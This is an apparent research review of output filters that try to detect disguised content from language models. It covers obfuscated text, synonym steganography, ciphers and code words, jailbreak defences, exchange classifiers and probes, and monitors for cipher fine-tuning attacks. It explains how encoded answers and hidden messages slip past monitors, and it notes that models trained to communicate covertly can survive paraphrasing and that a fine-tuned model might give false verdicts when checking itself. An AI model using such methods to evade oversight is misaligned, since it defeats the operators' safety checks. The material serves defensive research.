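Three native speakers averaged 82.1 chrF on 500 of the sentences, so even a very good restoration scores well below 100. GPT-4.1 scored about 30 points lower than the speakers. This gap probably exaggerates the problem for a filter, because chrF penalizes a restoration that uses different words with the same meaning. On BERTScore, which is meant to compare meaning, GPT-4.1 scored 87.2 with five examples and the native speakers scored 95.6. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

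The fine-tuned models did worse on 144 real disguised reviews. Lee and colleagues call the drop slight, but Qwen2.5 fell from 36.3 to 22.0.

Training the classifier on disguised text may be better than rewriting the text. A multilingual classifier that Lee and colleagues trained only on plain Korean had an F1 score of 95.1 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text. After training on KOTOX, it scored 96.3 and 89.6. But the same rules produced the training and test disguises, so it could still fail on unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues tested restoration and classification separately, and didn't report how well a classifier does on restored text.

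### Reading, recovery and judgment in Chinese

If a model misjudges a disguised text, it may have misread the characters, misunderstood the message, or understood it and chosen the wrong label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored these steps separately in *SinoGlyphBench* by asking 12 models for the text as it appeared, the writer's intended message, and a final label.

The researchers disguised Chinese posts by splitting characters into their parts or by replacing parts with similar symbols from other scripts, like writing "vv" for "w". Across 176,916 comparisons with the undisguised posts, the models kept 75.7% of their originally correct decisions. The rate of missed harmful posts rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. The models kept fewer correct decisions when the disguise covered only the words that determined the label (77.3%) than when it covered only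 the rest of the post (81.6%).

Wang and colleagues recorded the first step at which each response went wrong. The share of responses that first went wrong at each step is a range because it depends on how closely a model's text had to match the reference.

| First mismatch | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reading the visible characters | 16.7–33.8% |
| Recovering the intended message | 9.6–14.6% |
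| Judging the message | 26.5–38.9% |

The reading figure probably overstates how often a rewriter would fail, because only the recovered message matters for a filter. If a model corrects a disguised character while copying it, the copy doesn't match the original text, so this counts as a reading error even if the model then recovers the right message.

Many of the judgment errors may have little to do with the disguise, so their high share may be weaker support than it seems for having one model restore the text and a better classifier judge it. In a balanced subset, the models gave the reference label to only about 65% of the undisguised posts. Human annotators didn't agree well either, with a score of only 0.33 on kappa, another measure of agreement, before they resolved their differences.

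People could undo the disguises. Two annotators correctly identified 99.13% of the disguised characters without seeing any context. Warning the models about the disguise raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, so adding a sentence about disguised text to a classifier's instructions probably won't help much.

Both studies used the kind of text people post online. A chatbot's answer is usually longer, which gives the rewriting model more context but also more chances to make a mistake.

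### Destroying messages hidden in word choice

Metere designed a monitor for AI agents that puts rewriting to the second use, after normalizing the characters. An agent could hide a secret in its choice of synonyms, with "whisk" standing for 0 and "beat" for 1. To stop this, an operator would run one of two methods. The first uses fixed rules to replace every word in a group of synonyms with one standard word, and it also standardizes contractions and active and passive sentences. The second has a language model rephrase the whole message.

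Metere measured only the rule-based version. He hid random bits in messages using four codes, with 40 trials for each, then tried to recover them. He recovered almost every bit without the defence and 51.6% with it, about what guessing would achieve. However, he had written both the codes and the defence, so the result doesn't show how the rules would handle someone else's code.

He left rewriting with a language model out of the benchmark because its results vary from run to run and it requires a live model. He argues that it must be stronger than substituting synonyms from a list, because it regenerates the whole text. That is plausible but unproven, since a model asked to rephrase a sentence may well keep the word "whisk". If the model is unavailable, the monitor sends the message without rephrasing it.

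In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested rewriting on answers from two open language models. When they rewrote every answer, the receiver could not recover the complete message in 103 of 104 cases where one was hidden in synonyms. When they rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to give few false alarms, the defence stopped only one message. Making the detector more sensitive improved protection, but the defence then also changed 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message.

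So an operator who wants this protection probably has to rewrite nearly everything, which takes an extra model run for each answer. Even then, some content may get through. As Dimgba and Williams point out, a receiver who fails to recover a complete message may still have learned something.

Hiding a whole recipe in synonyms takes a lot of text. At 5 bits per letter, the 81-letter recipe line about whisking flour, eggs and milk needs 405 bits, or 405 choices between two synonyms. Synonym codes are better suited to passwords than to recipes. Other methods can hold much more. Dimgba and Williams cite work by Norelli and Bronstein that hides one text inside another of the same length by controlling which tokens the model chooses. Rewriting should disrupt a code that depends on exact tokens, but it isn't certain to stop every scheme. Dimgba and Williams also cite experiments by Mathew and others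 in which models trained to communicate secretly sometimes did so despite paraphrasing.

### Earlier work on prompts

Researchers first used paraphrasing as a defence on prompts. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before another model answered it. They used this against nonsense strings that a search program adds to a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

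| Model | With the nonsense string | After paraphrasing | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt removed the string but kept the request. This protected Vicuna, which usually refused the request without the string, but not Alpaca, which nearly always answered it. Paraphrasing delivered answers should have a similar effect, breaking a code that depends on the wording but leaving a plain recipe intact. Paraphrasing prompts also lowered the quality of answers to harmless ones, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco.

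In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) make several rewritten copies of a prompt, using seven kinds of rewriting that range from correcting spelling to summarizing. The model answers each copy, and a majority vote decides whether the system refuses. They note that bigger changes remove attacks better but also distort harmless prompts more.

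A majority vote may be the wrong rule for an output filter. Suppose each rewrite has a 40% chance of restoring a disguised pancake recipe, independently of the others, and the classifier flags every restored copy. With five rewrites, at least three restore the recipe only 32% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single rewrite. Blocking the answer if any copy is flagged would catch the recipe 92% of the time. But each extra copy could cause a false alarm, as extra decoded candidates can.

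Back-translation comes closer to output filtering because it starts from the model's answer. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), a language model guesses what prompt could have produced the answer, and the defence relies on the original model to refuse that prompt if it is harmful. For a pancake recipe, the guess might be "How do I make pancakes?", which the cooking assistant refuses. If the guessing model can't read the form the recipe is in, it might guess "Write some random letters", which the assistant would have no reason to refuse.

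### Faithful and free rewriting

A rewriter can stay close to the original or change it freely, and both approaches cause problems. For example, suppose the answer is `Tonight, make this dish: cGFuY2FrZXM=`. A faithful rewriter that doesn't recognize Base64 might produce "For dinner tonight, cook cGFuY2FrZXM=". The classifier still can't read the string, and a user who receives this version can still decode it. A freer rewriter might write "Cook something nice tonight", which removes the hidden word but also leaves the classifier no sign that the original contained one.

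Free rewriting also damages text that has to be exact. It could turn 250 ml of milk into "about a cup", rename a variable in one line of a program but not in the next, or change the wording of a quotation. As with character normalization, this damage matters much more in the answer the user receives than in the copy given to the classifier. Rewriting every output is therefore a poor choice for a general assistant, though it may suit an agent that sends only short status messages.

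One remedy is to exclude exact text, such as web addresses and numbers, from rewriting, as Górski and colleagues did with their normalizer. But the excluded text can also contain hidden content. For example, the numbers `101 103 103` are the character codes for "egg".

The operator can ask for small, visible changes to the classifier's copy. *ReCAST* (2026) describes a model that restores disguised text messages and then checks them for fraud, gambling and pornography. Its instructions are to leave the text unchanged if the model is uncertain, and to list each disguised passage next to its restored form. Such a list would let a filter's operator see what the model changed. Leaving text unchanged when the model is uncertain reduces invented content, but it also lets an unfamiliar encoding reach the classifier unchanged.

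It makes sense to run ordinary decoders first and use the language model on what remains. A program can also check some of the model's decodings. If the model decodes `cGFuY2FrZXM=` as "pancakes", the program can encode "pancakes" in Base64 and compare the result with the original string. This catches invented decodings, but only when the model's output includes a rule that the program can run.

### Rewriters that refuse, tone down or obey

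Jain and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, which they saw as a possible extra layer of protection. A refusal does add protection if it replaces the original text. But if the filter rewrites only a copy for the classifier to check, a refusal is as dangerous as one from a translator, because the classifier passes the refusal and the filter delivers the original harmful output.

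The filter should treat a refusal as a failed rewrite and try again with another model, ideally one without refusal training. Blocking every answer that the rewriter refuses would be simpler, but it would also block some harmless answers, because safety-trained models refuse some harmless text. The filter also has to recognize refusals reliably, and a search for stock phrases will miss some of them.

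A rewriter could tone down the text. If it turned "pancakes" into "a breakfast treat", the classifier might pass the recipe. In another test by Lee and colleagues, models had to restore toxic Korean text and make it harmless at the same time. Given five examples, the models often restored the text but kept its toxic meaning. That was a failure in their test, but a filter needs the original meaning kept so that the classifier can judge it. Fine-tuning on the task cut the average toxicity score of Qwen2.5's output from 11.5 to 4.4, so a model trained this way would be a bad choice for rewriting text for the classifier.

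Classifying the original as well as the rewrite solves the problem for plain text, but not for disguised text, which the classifier can read only in the toned-down version. An operator can measure the effect by disguising known pancake recipes, restoring them with the rewriter and counting how many the classifier no longer flags. If it flags 95% of the plain recipes and 80% of the restored ones, the rewriter is losing some of the evidence. Comparing the restored texts with the originals would show whether the rewriter toned them down or failed to decode them.

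A language model may treat the text it should rewrite as instructions. Jain and colleagues saw this happen accidentally when ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless prompt instead of paraphrasing it. A recipe consists mostly of instructions, and if an answer ends with "Shall I suggest a topping?", the rewriter might suggest one. Someone could also cause this deliberately by getting the assistant to include an instruction for the rewriter to describe the recipe as a salad.

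Metere's design uses a fixed prompt that marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. He says this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A filter can also check the result against the original, since a faithful restoration should have roughly the same length, numbers and sentence order. A salad recipe in place of a pancake recipe would probably fail that check. The check is less reliable for disguised text, because a correct restoration can also look very different from the original.

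## Ciphers and private codes whose key the filter never sees

If the cooking assistant writes a pancake recipe in a cipher, the user needs a key to read it. The filter doesn't have the key but can often work it out from the text alone, as people do with newspaper cryptograms. Its success depends mainly on the kind of cipher and the length of the text.

### How much text settles the key

The key to a simple substitution cipher is a list of 26 replacements, one for each letter. Suppose the filter finds the string `xqzwqrtl`. It could stand for "pancakes", "captains" or "fictions", because in all three words only the second and fifth letters match. In a longer text, a wrong list might still produce one real word, but it would produce nonsense elsewhere.

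In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined the unicity distance, the length of text at which only one key is likely to give a sensible message:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key in bits. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. D is the redundancy of the language per letter. A letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits if every string of letters were equally likely, but English text carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, so D is about 3.2 bits.

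The formula comes from counting how many wrong keys give sensible text by accident. Of all strings of n letters, a share of about 2^(−Dn) are sensible English. If wrong keys turn the text into more or less random strings, the number of keys that give sensible text by accident is about:

2^(H(K) − Dn)

This number falls to one when n equals H(K)/D. The table gives the result for five ciphers.

| Cipher | Number of keys | Key entropy | Unicity distance |
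|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar shift (including a shift of zero) | 26 | 4.7 bits | 1.5 letters |
| Vigenère with a nine-letter key | 26⁹ | 42.3 bits | 13 letters |
| Simple substitution | 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶ | 88.4 bits | 28 letters |
| AES with a 128-bit key | 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits | 40 letters |
| Random key as long as the message (n letters) | 26ⁿ | 4.7n bits | None |

The Vigenère cipher uses a repeating keyword to choose the Caesar shift for each letter. AES is a modern standard for encrypting computer data.

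In the last row, the key grows with the message. The formula gives 4.7n/3.2, or about 1.5n letters, which is always more than the n letters available. For example, `fjkymjfl` decrypts to "pancakes" with the key `qjxwmzbt` and to "omelette" with the key `rxgniqmh`. Both keys are equally likely, and every other eight-letter word has a key too, so the filter can learn only the length of the message.

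The distances are averages for running text, and single words are less redundant. If a dictionary lists 4,000 four-letter words out of 456,976 possible strings, the redundancy is only 1.7 bits per letter. This lower redundancy is why a shift of three can turn "cold" into "frog", even though four letters is well over the 1.5 letters in the table.

The filter's ability to solve a cipher depends on the total amount of text under one key. If an answer contains several short strings that seem to use the same cipher, the filter should join them before trying to solve them.

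### When a unique solution is out of reach

The unicity distance measures how much encrypted text is needed to identify the key, but not how much work it takes to find it. The recipe line about whisking flour, eggs and milk has 81 letters, about twice the unicity distance for AES, so only one key should turn the encrypted line back into English. But a computer trying a trillion keys per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all.

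AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and codebreakers know some shortcuts for breaking versions with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. Only the first two are practical, and the full ten rounds are even harder to break than seven.

Fluri and colleagues also tested whether language models can break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Each of the five models broke between 65% and 86% of 49 schemes that people already knew how to break. Two of the models found a new way to recover the full 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC, so a long key doesn't guarantee that a cipher is strong. However, the attack sends two queries to a system that holds the key, and a filter that has only the finished answer can't do that.

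The Vigenère cipher shows a milder version of the same gap. The usual attack sorts the letters into groups that share a shift, then solves each group as a Caesar cipher by counting letters. With a nine-letter key, the 81-letter recipe line leaves nine letters in each group, too few for reliable counts. A 900-letter recipe leaves 100 per group, which should be plenty. So this attack needs far more text than the 13 letters that should determine the key in principle.

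### Programs that solve simple substitutions

A simple substitution cipher has 4 × 10²⁶ keys, too many to try, but a program can find the right one by gradual improvement because a partly correct key gives partly readable text. One common method starts with a random key, swaps two of its letters, and keeps the swap if the decoded text's letter sequences become more common in English. Simulated annealing, a variant, sometimes accepts a worse key so that the search doesn't get stuck. Beam search builds the key one letter at a time and keeps only the most promising partial keys. None of these methods works on AES, because a key with one wrong bit gives text as random as any other wrong key does.

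In *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?*, Aldarrab and May (2020) trained a neural network to translate ciphertext into plaintext. They first replaced each cipher letter with its frequency rank, so the most common letter became 0, the next 1, and so on. This makes texts encrypted with different keys look alike. Without this step, the network got 71.75% of the characters wrong in 256-character texts.

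The table compares their solver with an earlier beam search by Kambhatla and colleagues. Each figure is the average share of wrong characters over 50 English texts.

| Characters in the text | Beam search | Neural solver |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.8% | 19.4% |
| 32 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 64 | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% |

Errors drop steeply between 16 and 32 characters, which fits the unicity distance of 28 letters. Either solver should return the 81-letter recipe line almost intact. The neural solver processed about 400 characters per second on one graphics chip, so a 1,000-character recipe would take about 2.5 seconds. That is slow for a check on every answer but acceptable for the few that a detector flags.

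Aldarrab and May also tested conditions that an output filter is likely to meet. Removing the spaces between words raised the error rate at 256 characters only from 0 to 0.77%. A version trained on 14 languages averaged 0.68% without being told which language it was solving. Mistakes in the cipher text did more damage, raising the error rate to 5.9% when the researchers inserted, deleted or changed 10% of the characters and to 16.2% when they altered 20%. Language models also make mistakes when they encipher their own answers, so a filter will probably receive text with some of these errors. A classifier could probably still recognize a recipe with 6% of its letters wrong, but it is less likely to recognize one with 16% wrong.

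A newer solver is more accurate on short texts, though perhaps by less than reported. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) report an error rate of 1.09% on texts under 128 characters, compared with 7.68% for Aldarrab and May's neural solver, a reduction of 86%. But 7.68% is the average of that solver's error rates for 16, 32 and 64 characters, and 16-character texts account for more than four-fifths of it. The 1.09% figure comes from a collection of quotations with a different mix of lengths.

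ALICE's results by text length are more useful to a filter's designer. ALICE made at most one error in more than 90% of texts of about 75 characters. On texts shorter than 30 characters, it often made five or more, which Shen and Smith attribute to the unicity distance.

A solver returns its best guess even when the text is too short to determine the key. For `xqzwqrtl`, that guess might be "pancakes" or "captains", depending on which word the solver's training made more likely. The filter should give little weight to solutions of fewer than about 30 letters, whether they look harmful or harmless. With 81 letters, a wrong key will almost never produce readable English, so a readable solution is strong evidence that the key is right.

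### Language models as codebreakers

Tests in 2025 gave little support for using one general language model in place of a solver for each cipher. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) gave seven models 501 texts in each of nine forms. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decrypted 98% of the Caesar texts exactly, but only 1% of the Vigenère texts and none of the AES texts. All the Caesar texts used a shift of three, the most familiar one, so the 98% may reflect familiarity with that shift rather than an ability to find an unknown key.

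A model's failure in these tests doesn't mean the text was hard to decode. Maskey and colleagues class RSA, another modern encryption method, as hard, and no model solved more than about 1% of the RSA texts. But they used numbers so small that each can hold only one character, and the same character always became the same number. This makes their version a simple substitution cipher, which an ordinary solver should break.

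The models tested on Vigenère ciphers in *CipherBank* similarly had the information they needed but used poor technique. Each problem came with three examples of plain text and its encrypted form, and subtracting the plain text from the encrypted text, letter by letter, gives the key. The best model, o1, still solved only 7.25% of the problems.

Nearly correct decodings are a particular risk for a filter. In the study by Maskey and colleagues, one model turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations", and another replaced the name of a gene-editing technique with "blue box". Most of each sentence was right, and the result was at least partly fluent. A model that made the same kind of error in a recipe could replace "pancakes" with "omelettes", and the filter would pass the answer. The filter can catch this error by having the model output the key as well as the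 text, then applying the key with a program. It can also check that no two cipher letters stand for the same plain letter. Shen and Smith found that general language models often break this rule.

A newer model also failed when it had to work out both the language and the key. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered text in five languages with a random letter substitution. They told GPT-5.1 to guess the language, identify the method, decipher the text and translate it into English. Its deciphered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU in every language, and it usually guessed that the language was English. They note that solving such ciphers takes a lot of text, but a paragraph is several times the unicity distance, the length needed in principle for a cipher to have only one solution. Aldarrab and May's much smaller network had an error rate of 0.2% on French texts of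 256 characters.

Models that can run programs and search the web have since done far better. On 30 September 2026 the engineer Carter Church announced that GPT-6 Astra had deciphered an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the text is about 1,300 signs long and uses 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet. The model found a partial key online that covered 33 of the signs. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, it worked out the rest with its own simulated-annealing program.

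The letter was long enough to have only one solution. If each of the 155 signs can stand for any of 26 letters, the key has about 730 bits of entropy. Given the redundancy of English, the unicity distance is roughly 230 signs, so the letter's 1,300 signs are ample even if French redundancy differs somewhat. Church argues similarly that a wrong key would have almost no chance of producing coherent text.

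People have solved other old ciphers with AI too. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the AFP news agency that people had solved most of them with AI since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*). He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. In an account from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, the writer says that Claude Fable 5.1 solved an old cipher after other models had failed. The writer had told it to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

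These reports describe successes and omit the number of failed attempts. The decoding also took far more time than a live filter has; the Napoleonic letter took six hours. The language model succeeded by running a search program. The operator of a chat filter can run such a program directly on simple ciphers, which is cheaper, and keep the language model for long texts that the program can't solve.

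### Private codes that already make sense

Suppose the user and the cooking assistant have agreed that "potatoes" means "pancakes". The assistant writes, "Fry the potatoes in butter until golden, then turn them over." The user reads this as an instruction for pancakes, but the filter receives a sensible sentence about potatoes.

The filter could treat "potatoes" as a possible code word and try other meanings. "Pancakes" fits, but so do "onions", "sausages" and "fritters". If 50 foods fit in place of "potatoes" and 10 fats fit in place of "butter", the sentence has 500 sensible readings, and nothing in it indicates that the one about pancakes is correct.

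Codebreaking relies on wrong keys producing nonsense, and this assumption fails for code words. Changing one letter of a correct substitution key breaks words throughout the text, but changing one entry in a list of code words only replaces one noun with another, and the sentence stays grammatical. Because wrong keys still produce normal English, the effective redundancy D in Shannon's formula is close to zero, and the unicity distance has no limit.

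The assumption also fails for the simplest wrong key, which leaves the text unchanged. Ordinary ciphertext is gibberish, which gives the filter a reason to start decoding, but the potato sentence already reads as a good answer. Text encrypted with a random key as long as the message is just as impossible to decode without the key, but it looks random, so a detector can flag it.

The sentence provides no evidence of a code if the assistant would be just as likely to write it for a user who wants potatoes. The same was true of the waffle recipe that stood for pancakes. If 1 in 10,000 such sentences hides a pancake instruction, the chance that this one does is also 1 in 10,000, however good the classifier is.

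A longer answer may provide evidence of a code because more details have to fit the innocent reading. "Whisk the flour, eggs and milk, then pour the potatoes into the pan" makes no sense as a potato recipe. Hiding the complete recipe would also take code words for the batter and most of the ingredients. The innocent reading is more convincing when the two dishes are alike, as with waffles and pancakes. But if a waffle recipe works nearly as well for pancakes, users can already get most of what the policy is meant to withhold.

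Some private codes use metaphors or riddles instead of a fixed word list. Cunningham and colleagues found both among the disguises in outputs. A filter may be able to solve a riddle if its clues rely on general knowledge, but the link between "potatoes" and "pancakes" exists only in the agreement between the user and the model.

### What the general limit leaves possible

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model can apply any reversible transformation and the user may know how to undo it, no filter can determine from the output alone whether its meaning is allowed. Any harmless text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must never miss a forbidden text would have to block everything.

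The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that filters are useless. It covers every possible transformation, including ones that nobody would use. For example, one transformation turns an entire pancake recipe into the word "yes". To decode it, a user would need a table that already contained the recipe, so they would learn almost nothing from the model. The theorem also assumes that the model applies the transformation correctly, which Glukhov and colleagues admit may not hold for a model without tools such as a code interpreter.

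One proposed design avoids most of the problem by delivering only texts from an approved list. If a cooking assistant could only choose among 512 stored recipes, each answer could convey at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits of hidden information. The assistant would also be much less useful, because it couldn't answer questions nobody had prepared for.

Even without the whole key, a filter for free text can recover part of a message, and it needs only enough to classify the answer. In the Napoleonic letter, five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, but people can still read the letter. A private code leaves everything outside its word list in plain English. Resting a batter for half an hour and turning something over when bubbles appear both suggest pancakes, whatever the answer calls them.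 An operator can test how well a classifier uses such clues by replacing the main nouns in known pancake recipes with other foods and counting how many recipes it still flags.

A failed decoding also gives some information. If a solver that normally needs fewer than 100 letters fails on 500, the text is probably not a simple substitution cipher in any language the solver covers. It could be a stronger cipher, random data or a text with too many mistakes. The failure may justify suspicion, but it doesn't show that the content is forbidden.

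The theorem applies to checks on the output text, so it may not apply to a check that uses other information. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes probes that read the model's activations and detect a malicious request before the model answers. The probes stayed accurate when the model had to shift each letter of its answer three places in the alphabet, though their confidence fell slightly. This is one of the simplest ciphers, so the result is little evidence of how the probes would perform on private codes.

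Breaking weak ciphers also makes hiding content harder. If the filter can solve Caesar shifts and simple substitutions, a user needs a stronger cipher or a list of code words, and the model has to apply it without making the answer much worse. The model usually gets the key or word list from the conversation, where an exchange classifier may find it.

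## Classifying the output together with the conversation

A language model can write in a private code only if it has the key. If a cooking assistant calls pancakes "umbrellas" because a user asked it to, the key is in the conversation, which the operator also has. A filter that reads the conversation along with the output may be able to decode an answer that looks harmless by itself.

### Where the key is

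| Where the key is | What a filter gains from more context |
|---|---|
| In the same conversation | The key, if the filter reads far enough back |
| In an earlier conversation | The key, if the filter receives whatever the service carries over |
| In the model's weights, after fine-tuning | Nothing from the conversation, though the training data may reveal the key |
| Agreed elsewhere | Nothing, unless the model gets the key from a file or web page that the filter can also read |

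More context helps most when the key is in the same conversation. If a user writes "From now on, call pancakes umbrellas", an exchange classifier receives the same key as the model. The key can also be implicit. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes code words in chat on a gaming platform whose meaning came from the messages just before them. The classifier has to read as much of the conversation as the model does, because a key given near the beginning can still affect an answer a hundred messages later.

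A model normally starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so it can use an old key only if the service has a memory feature or the user supplies the key again. In both cases the key becomes part of the text the model reads, which the operator can also pass to the classifier.

If two people agree on a code outside the conversation and don't tell the model, it can't write in that code. For example, a user who asks for a potato recipe but means pancakes gets a recipe for potatoes. But an assistant that can open files or web pages might find a list of the code words in one of them, so its filter should check those files and pages too.

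### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic replaces the separate input and output classifiers. It works in three steps:

1. It scores the user's request before the model starts its answer.
2. While the model writes, it takes the new tokens in batches and scores each batch in the context of the whole conversation.
3. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

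Suppose a user asks the assistant to call pancakes "umbrellas". The classifier might allow this request because it could be part of a word game. When the answer reaches "turn the umbrella once bubbles appear", the classifier can connect that sentence with the earlier request and stop the answer.

Processing the whole conversation again for every batch would take a lot of compute. Prompt caching avoids this by storing the results of computations on earlier text, so the classifier processes only the new tokens.

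The team used its input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, without further training for this task. They expected classifying the output together with the conversation to help in two ways. When a user scatters a request in harmless-looking pieces, the request often becomes recognizable once the model puts the pieces together in its answer. Code words are easier to interpret next to the message that introduced them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer that used harmless names for chemicals.

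### What the red-teaming comparison can show

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed each system by offering people money to break it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

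Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The first rate is about 2.1 times the second, although the paper's introduction gives 2.2.

These counts are too small to measure the improvement precisely. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, an exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be much better or somewhat worse. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. These calculations may understate the uncertainty, because one successful red-teamer can find several related attacks.

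The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The team doesn't think this matters much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. The difference could still have affected the result in either direction, since a more capable model may refuse more harmful requests but may also write better disguised answers.

The exchange classifier also uses a larger model, Haiku, than the older system did, so the improvement could come from the larger model, the added conversation or both. The larger model also explains why the new checks need about 50% more computation than the old ones. A fairer test of context would run the same classifier on the same answers, with and without the conversation.

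Four of the 13 attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending 27 hours on average to find one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. This is encouraging, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

### Independent tests

Tests from outside Anthropic cover only part of the question. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests the same classifiers with the prompt alone and with the prompt and answer together. It scores them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every harmful exchange above every harmless one. After fine-tuning on the study's own data, four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with the prompt alone, while the best classifier scored 0.885 when it also received the answer.

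This is strong evidence for giving classifiers the answer as well as the prompt. But the classifiers had the prompt in both conditions, so the test doesn't measure how much the prompt helps a classifier that already has the answer. Someone running an output classifier would need to know how much it helps before adding the conversation.

None of these systems is unbreakable. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an automated way past Anthropic's classifiers, though it doesn't specify the version. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

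### A cheaper cascade with probes

Cunningham and colleagues then used cascades to reduce the computation required. In the first cascade, a small exchange classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer.

The probe is cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway. By the team's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

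final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. The 95% intervals again treat vulnerabilities as independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Cost of the checks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 18.7 (10–32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 (1–32) | 150% | 0.038% |
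| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 8.8 (3–21) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the systems by robustness from the counts. The cost differences are far clearer, though part of the saving in both cascades comes from general software improvements. The table also omits that experts working outside the bounty programme found attacks on the third system that worked across all the questions.

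The final system's 0.05% rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial run on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would flag about 500. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be slightly lower than 0.05%.

That rate applies to a narrow policy about weapons, and a broader policy can affect many more users. Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5 passes some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no handover, so up to 5% could. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company later retrained the biology classifier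 to flag fewer harmless requests.

A probe might help with encoded answers by reading the content before the model encodes it. To replace "pancake" with "umbrella", the model probably has to represent the idea of a pancake first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This suggests that the probe picks up different information from the classifiers, but they don't report separate results for coded answers.

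### When fine-tuning puts the key in the weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model can teach it a code, so that no later conversation contains the key. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested several monitors on this case in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B to use seven codes. Five replaced letters with other letters or numbers, and two hid words in lines of ordinary verse. The table shows how often each monitor caught harmful text in these codes.

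| Monitor | Five letter codes | Two verse codes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | 96.8–100% | 100% and 99.3% |

The separate Claude model didn't have the keys, but it had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so it could score 100% on the letter codes by detecting that the text was encoded. The encoding was harder to detect in the verse, which looks like ordinary language. The fine-tuned model can read the code, but the customer who fine-tuned it may also have trained it to give false verdicts.

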